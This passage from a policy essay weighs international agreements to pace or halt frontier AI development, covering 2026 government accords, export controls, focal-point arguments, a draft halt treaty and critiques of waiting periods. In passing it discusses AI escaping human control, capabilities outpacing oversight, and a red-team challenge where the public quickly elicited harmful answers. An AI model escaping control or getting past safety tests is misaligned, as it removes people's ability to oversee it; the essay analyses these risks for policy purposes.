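The five principles in Amodei's November essay do not include an antitrust exemption. Frontier companies would hardly need one if Congress imposed a waiting period or capability thresholds on all of them, because each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Amodei also wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules, and thezvi agrees.

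### What governments have agreed

| Agreement | Parties | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| US–China talks, 25 September 2026 | United States and China | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | The US president and six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | Shared testing methods, incident reporting and the means to shut models down |
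| Shenzhen talks, 19 November | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | G20 members, if they agree in 2027 | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use of AI for good |

All of these concern safety, incidents or the use of AI, and none commits anyone to a particular pace of development. Some could support a pacing agreement later. For example, rivals that can quickly ask each other about a suspicious incident are less likely to abandon an agreement over a false alarm.

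The White House accord has the widest membership among American developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged industry-wide steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. An auditor could make a developer's safety claims more believable, but can't check whether the developer is keeping to a speed limit unless one has been set.

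Trump accepts that AI is risky but objects to controls that would slow it. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that he also thought the technology had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. The US government has little capacity of its own to measure the risk. Its testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

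### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi set up their AI dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports the White House as saying that both countries had agreed to speak of "super intelligence" and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, and that they expected the next round of talks by November. China's list of results called the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state media supplement in the Los Angeles Times.

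The incident channel was still unfinished two months later. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments expected to settle its details in the coming days. Even a working channel would carry only what each government chose to report, so it would help after an accident like the one at Hugging Face but would not expose a state that was secretly breaking a limit on AI development.

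Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two presidents agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow agreement, since few leaders want to give up the decision to go to war. Both governments could keep to it while developing AI as fast as they liked.

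In its account of talks with the United States, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI always under human control. That principle is compatible with pacing, but equally with fast development by a government that trusts its own controls.

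Bessent gave the main American objection to slowing down. He argued that American developers must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. By this reasoning, the United States should continue development to stay ahead even if Chinese models are weak, and it has more reason to hurry if they are strong. A slowdown would be acceptable only if China slowed down too, and the two governments have not announced any talks about that.

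China's public objections concern access to AI more than the speed of its development. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries. A limit that kept China behind the United States would conflict with this position. Xi might find a shared limit easier to accept, especially if it came with access to chips.

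Some people in China also distrust those asking for restraint. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, only days before it suggested slowing down. The paper came from a university centre, not the government, but Chinese officials who share its view may see an American company's six-week delay as publicity instead of a reason to reciprocate.

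### Restraint by export control

The United States has a policy of slowing AI development only in China. American companies need licences to sell advanced chips there, and the best chip Chinese customers may buy is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing chips.

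Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, export controls could give American developers more time to be careful. Amodei supports the controls for this reason and wants Washington to keep them while it negotiates with China about safety. China has less reason to trust the negotiations if it thinks their purpose is to preserve an American lead.

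China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November restrictions. Beijing could readily retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month. An agreement on AI would therefore have to survive disputes over chips and minerals, either of which could give a government an excuse to leave.

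### The Paris call and the Manchester Compact

France gathered a different group. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands among the nine governments that signed on 9 November, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the nine companies. The United States and China, which would both have to agree on a global pace, had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported the launch. Google and Meta had not signed either.

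Developers that signed the declaration committed to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is the closest the declaration comes to a pause, but it does not say when developers must stop, and no outsider can order them to. They also committed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough.

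Other parts of the declaration could be useful to a later agreement. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the best source of information about hidden projects. The signatories also plan to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format, which would make developers easier to compare. But the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Cohere signed even though its chief executive had called the plan to pace AI a cartel, and Anthropic released two frontier models on the day of the signing. Both actions are consistent with the declaration, which doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

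The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to the question of pace on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He was quoting a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was highly uncertain about this, but it found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Under the definition of pacing, this lack of evidence would be a reason to hold capabilities back until the evidence improves.

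Burnham instead proposed a Manchester Compact for the G20 group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes. None of these guardrails limits capability or speed. But if governments took the first literally, they would have to stop developers from building systems that people could not monitor, which is close to the threshold OpenAI proposed the same day.

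The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could include the two governments missing from Paris. Trump's opposition to international controls makes a strong text unlikely. The schedule is also slow, because the leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027. A developer that produced a new generation of models every four months would complete about three before then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, and the AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

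## Is a partial limit harder to hold than a ban?

A ban on more powerful AI would be easier to state and police than a limit on its pace, but its members would give up more and so have more reason to leave. Which would last longer depends largely on how much danger the members see and how long they need to hold back. Durability is also a poor guide to safety, because developers often find it easiest to keep the limits that slow them least.

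### "Some gas" and "no gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how enemies manage to limit a war when they can barely talk to each other. He argued that each side must guess where the other expects it to stop, so both tend to settle on a line that stands out. His best-known example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies chose not to use against each other's forces in the Second World War. "No gas" was a simple rule, while allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Rules such as "only against soldiers" or "only by defenders" might have made sense, but neither side could assume that the other would pick the same one.

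A conspicuous line also gives a negotiator somewhere to stop retreating. According to Schelling, someone who has demanded 60% and falls back to 50% can hold firm there, but if they fall back to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep retreating.

Most proposals for pacing AI set limits that, like 49% rather than 50%, don't stand out from nearby numbers. If a treaty let developers spend 5% of their computing power on capability research, a government that wanted 6% could fairly ask why the limit was 5%, and if it won, it could ask for 7% the next year. Amodei's waiting period has the same weakness, because 14, 60 and 90 days are all points on a scale and none is as conspicuous as the rule "Never use a frontier model to build its successor." A pace also has to change as safety research advances, so the parties would have to renegotiate it repeatedly.

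But Schelling was writing mainly about unspoken agreements. He thought conspicuous lines still matter when the parties can talk, though probably less. The naval powers kept battleships to 35,000 tons for over a decade, and the superpowers later kept to 6,000 warheads each. Neither number was conspicuous, but the parties had agreed to it in writing and could check compliance. The bigger problem for an AI limit is that the parties would struggle to measure compliance, and better algorithms would keep making the number out of date.

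Gas was also fairly easy to give up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes restraint in chemical and biological weapons partly to their limited military value, since they are unreliable and hard to control. AI, by contrast, is valuable to armies and to the whole economy. A conspicuous rule doesn't guarantee compliance either. The Soviet Union secretly broke the total ban on biological weapons.

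*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear limits among the conditions that help arms control succeed, but also predicts that broad bans on AI will fail because the technology has so many uses. The clearest limit, a broad ban, may therefore be one that few governments would accept.

### Cover for forbidden work

Katzke and Futerman draw on Coe and Vaynman to argue that arms control works best when a forbidden technology is easy to tell apart from permitted ones and has few links to a state's other activities. Under a partial limit on AI, the forbidden work would be hard to tell apart from the permitted work and would have many links to a state's other activities. Scher suggests that inspectors treat researchers as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles banned work. Under a pacing agreement, almost everyone at a frontier developer would fit that description.

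Suppose inspectors catch 90% of forbidden experiments but also wrongly flag 5% of permitted ones. If developers run 9,900 permitted experiments and 100 forbidden ones, inspectors will flag 585, of which only 90, or 15%, are real violations. If a ban leaves only 500 permitted experiments of a similar kind, inspectors will flag 115, and 78% will be real. The inspectors are no more skilled in the second case, but the cheat has less cover. (These numbers are invented.)

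### A draft agreement for a halt

The most developed proposal for a stop comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

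| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Nobody may do it |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Needs no permission |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect | Nobody may do it |
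| Running existing models and building narrow tools, such as self-driving cars | May continue |

Some existing models exceed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect small companies as well as large ones.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues want to start early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments must control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who can train one. More chips will also have spread by then, perhaps to secret sites.

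The proposal would restrict research because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the limits on training, by about threefold a year on past trends. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate it cites is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

The best argument that a ban would last longer than a partial limit is that it would suppress more research. If credible penalties cut frontier research by at least 90%, as Scher guesses, and progress slowed in proportion, a cap would take at least ten years to weaken as much as it would in one year at today's rate of progress. Parties to a pacing agreement that let most research continue would have to revise its cap far more often. But a small group of lawbreakers could achieve much more with AI systems that can do research.

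However, the proposed halt is less simple than "no gas" because it depends on limits of 10^24 operations, 10^22 operations and 16 chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the parties could change the training limits during or after negotiations, so a government could ask for 10^25 just as it could ask for a faster pace. A ban as conspicuous as "no gas" would allow no advanced AI chips at all. Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled the industry needed to make the chips, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild it, which would give others much more time to respond to a breakout. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Their plan therefore also gives up some security for other benefits, though much less than a pacing agreement would.

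Any agreement also has to cover enough countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They say that governments do not yet have the political will for their plan, and suggest building up to it through transparency and other less demanding steps.

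### What members would give up

Members of a pacing agreement would keep getting better AI, so they would gain less by leaving than members of a ban would. In a worked example from Fudenberg and Koh's model of two profit-seeking developers, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each developer and racing is worth 0.345. By the same formulas, staying permanently at the starting level is worth 1/3, or about 0.333. Both developers would therefore rather pace than race, and would rather race than stop for good. A permanent stop becomes better than racing only when the hazard exceeds 1.

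A government that feared human extinction as well as lost profit might prefer to stop even if the hazard were much lower. Still, the comparison suggests that a ban requires more fear than a pacing agreement. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a moratorium requires more fear when it gives up the prize altogether.

A ban may also have to last longer than a partial limit. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, doubts that governments could keep up a halt for decades. He points to the number of countries and companies that could develop AI unsafely, the difficulty of checking research, and the chance that new leaders will pull out. If each of two governments had a 5% chance per year of leaving an agreement, the agreement would have a 60% chance of lasting five years but only a 13%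 chance of lasting 20.

Those odds would be the same for a pacing agreement that had to last 20 years. Pacing has an advantage here only if it helps solve the safety problem sooner. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of restraint should be to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to count on AI for this, because early systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem, and more capable systems would be more dangerous to build.

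Researchers could still study today's models during a halt, and Amodei says these already show many of the relevant faults. Pacing adds the chance to study faults that appear only in newer models. Those may be the most important to understand, but developers would have to create the danger to study it.

Pacing may also attract broader support at home. thezvi argues that most people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want, and object only to an extreme acceleration. Such a coalition can include people who would never support a ban. But a ban is less unpopular than this suggests, judging by the Future of Life Institute's poll. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, people would also keep the AI products they already use, which should make a halt easier to tolerate.

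### How long would others have to respond?

Gan's equations suggest that continued progress gives a leader more time before a cheat can overtake it. But every permitted advance also brings developers closer to a dangerous model, which leaves everyone less time before a cheat can build one.

Suppose a dangerous system is 12 months of full-speed work away. If developers move at a quarter of full speed for two years, they complete six months of that work. A developer that then broke the limit and worked at full speed would need only six more months, or three if better AI had doubled the speed of research. If developers had stopped completely, with no new chips and no better methods, a developer that broke the ban would still need 12 months.

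A government that mainly fears a rival's dominance may feel safer under a paced agreement. One that fears anyone losing control of AI has more reason to prefer a halt. Better AI could help inspectors find violations sooner, but it would have to cut detection times at least as fast as it cut the time needed to build a dangerous system.

### Slower, but still too fast

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the developers' proposals would fail even if everyone kept to them. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls comparing Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour when he needs to stop. After reading Amodei's November essay, Häggström changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

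His reason was Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. If AI escaped human control after six more generations, and all progress stopped during each wait, the rule would delay the escape by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Under the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about 12 to 18 months. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models.

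Häggström wants developers to stop whether or not their rivals do, but even someone who rejects that advice can accept his point about speed. Anthropic could probably keep its 14-day rule for years because the rule is such a small burden, but keeping it would not show whether 14 days is enough.

Suppose capability starts at the highest safe level, racing adds 40 units a year, and safety work raises the safe level by 10 units a year.

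| Agreed pace per year | Extra speed from cheating | Capability after two years if everyone complies |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 50 units above the safe level |
| 10 | 30 | At the safe level |
| 0 | 40 | 20 units below the safe level |

Developers have the least reason to cheat under the limit of 35, but it is the only one of the three that is unsafe even when everyone obeys it.

A driver in fog can sometimes slow down instead of stopping. *Stop AI Now* compares AI to a vehicle approaching a hidden cliff, but allows that someone going very slowly might see the edge in time. With a one-second reaction and hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres per hour, 28 metres from 50, and three metres from 10. Whether 50 is slow enough depends on how far the driver can see. Similarly, whether a pace of AI development is slow enough depends on how early tests can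 reveal a dangerous capability and how quickly developers can then stop.

Pacing in the strict sense answers Häggström's objection in principle, but when nobody knows how fast a pace safety work can keep up with, the safe pace may be zero. The objection still applies to any plan that proposes a specific delay without evidence that it is long enough.

A limit can also slow AI development too much. Carlsmith points out that about 0.75% of people die each year, and he guesses that other threats, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, further delay is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. A halt that cut the risk from 20% to 10% in five years would easily pass this test, but extending it for ten more years to cut the risk by another half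 a point would not. Longer delays are easier to justify without the very strong assumption that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths. Carlsmith expects at least a few years of delay to be worthwhile if governments could coordinate well.

### Pacing up to a line, then stopping

Governments could combine a partial limit with a ban by letting developers advance to a fixed capability level, then requiring them to stop until the parties had met agreed conditions. Plan A works this way. Carlsmith prefers a series of such stops, with developers needing approval at each new level. Regulators could adjust the standards for approval if unapproved projects were catching up.

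Finke suggests drawing the line at capabilities such as copying itself without help, doing a large share of today's intellectual work, or carrying out cyberattacks of a certain severity. A cap on computing power needs regular revision because it measures danger only indirectly. A line that measured danger directly would not need that revision, but nobody has yet defined one that developers couldn't game.

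Under a combined design, members would receive new benefits until they reached the line, and safety researchers could study newer models in the meantime. The line could also be easier to recognise than a percentage, since "No AI may build its successor without people" sounds almost as simple as "no gas". But it may be in the wrong place. Amodei describes AI's role in AI research as a broad spectrum, and a developer could comply by having one employee approve everything the AI did with little scrutiny.

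Developers would also have to stop before their models became dangerous. If a new generation of models could gain up to 20 units of capability and tests could understate a model's ability by 10, developers would have to stop at least 30 units short of the dangerous level. If nobody can say how large the next jump might be, there may be no safe line beyond today's frontier. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping now for this reason. A later halt would also be harder to hold than one that began today, because anyone who cheated would start with better models and probably more chips. Governments could reduce that advantage by limiting chip production before developers reached the line.

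A fixed limit would also change the balance between rivals, because once the leader stopped, followers could legally continue until they caught up. China would have more reason to join such an agreement than one that froze it in second place, but the United States would have to accept losing its lead.

The parties would then have to agree on when to resume. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These conditions are demanding, but meeting easier ones can give false assurance. Finke describes a safety test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

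What happens if the parties can't agree may matter as much as the conditions. If the halt ends by default, a government that wants to race only has to refuse every proposal. If it continues by default, any government that benefits from the halt can keep it from ending, and an impatient rival may decide to cheat.
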